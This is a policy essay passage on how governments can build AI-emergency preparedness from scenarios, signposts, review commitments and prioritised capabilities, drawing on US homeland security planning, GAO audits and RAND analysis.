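The American government had already built a national list of capabilities from an unbalanced set of scenarios. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 planning scenarios for emergencies. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and pandemic influenza. The council left out emergencies for which it thought responders were already well prepared, including floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. Officials deliberately ignored how likely each scenario was because they considered the likelihood of terrorism too uncertain to estimate.

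Mengesha and colleagues use this as a warning that a biased set of scenarios produces a biased list of capabilities. However, GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the list applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as terrorist attacks. For example, a fire brigade needs much the same search and rescue skills after a bomb as after an earthquake. The bias was clearest in prevention, where every capability was about terrorism, and in grants, which local officials considered too focused on it. In 2006 Congress passed a law (published by GovInfo) that allows new planning scenarios to reflect the relative risk of all hazards.

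Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND report that planning for demanding scenarios often yields tools that also work in easier ones. The 30 shared capabilities support this, but Britain's influenza plan is a counterexample, because planning for up to 750,000 deaths did not help officials suppress a disease that spread differently. Planners therefore need scenarios that vary in how the harm happens as well as how severe it is. In the office layoffs scenario, doubling the dismissals would test whether an insurance fund is large enough, while a hiring freeze would test whom it covers.

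### Signposts and the time they leave

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead officials to question plans that assume AGI is a long way off. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development suggests that the second may not be far away, although the two percentages measure slightly different things.

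A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. In the invented timeline, insurers stop hiring in autumn 2027 and start dismissing people in March 2028. If a state needs two years to pass a law and build up its insurance fund, the hiring freeze comes far too late to be the signal to begin. Sarma and colleagues would tie labour policy to visible effects, but even there they want governments to build the insurance and retraining systems beforehand. The freeze could still be the signal to pay out money or open training places that the state had already arranged.

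Some measures should begin before any signpost appears. Research programmes and expert training take years to produce results, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to support both continuously. They also warn that annual reviews would be too slow if AI changed drastically in the late 2020s. The most informative evidence is how far AI has automated AI research, but the companies hold that evidence, and each may hesitate to publish it unless its competitors do the same.

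It is less clear whether a signpost should trigger action automatically. AI developers have made "if-then commitments", under which a dangerous capability triggers specified safety measures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these commitments settle who must act and how without predicting when the capability will appear, but companies set different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether an AI has crossed one. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" for governments. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, without dramatic changes in policy. People struggle to define such thresholds in advance, and argue about how much they matter when AI crosses them.

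A reasonable compromise is to require a review whenever a signpost is reached, but let the government decide how to respond. It could commit a named minister to publish a decision within 30 days, including the reasons if the decision is to do nothing. It could reserve automatic action for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as putting the incident-response team on call. The review should also cover the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the American planning scenarios, which date from the mid-2000s, went on shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

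### More preparations than anyone can afford

One objection to this approach is that there are too many scenarios to prepare for. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertainties and 47 possible answers in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. If every scenario adds a few preparations, no government can pay for them all.

Kilian and colleagues used expert forecasts to reduce their millions of combinations to four scenarios. This saves work, but it again relies on the forecasts that planners distrusted. Planners can also combine the preparations. American officials turned their 15 scenarios into more than 1,600 tasks, selected about 300 critical ones, and grouped these into the 36 capabilities. In a later exercise, the American disaster agency FEMA (2020) started with 59 threats and hazards, chose the nine scenarios that would strain the country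 most, and measured their effects in 29 standard ways. The number of scenarios can grow much faster than the number of capabilities because the same rescue team or emergency fund is useful in many scenarios.

A shorter list still doesn't show how much the preparations would cost. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that gaps remained in the country's emergency capabilities despite years of federal grants. According to HSToday, which covers homeland security, the auditors also found that FEMA had not worked out what resources the federal government would need to close them. The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues would not help much with this. Mengesha and colleagues treat money as a low-level side effect, so a cheap capability and an expensive one can get the same score.

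Spreading money thinly can also waste it. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 work only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). For a threat like loss of control, a government that can pay for only half the response may do better to spend the money on prevention.

People often answer the objection by saying that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument can justify almost any expense, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Money spent on a speculative threat can't be spent on present problems, and hasty rules can favour large companies or hamper useful defences. Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritising measures that would help in many futures, such as technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems. Mengesha and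 colleagues would add cheap protection against the worst cases.

Some first steps cost very little. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied governments already work. After that, money should go first to preparations that would help against many threats and that nobody could improvise. Some threats will still go without preparation. For each, a government can record why it decided not to prepare and which signpost would make it reconsider.
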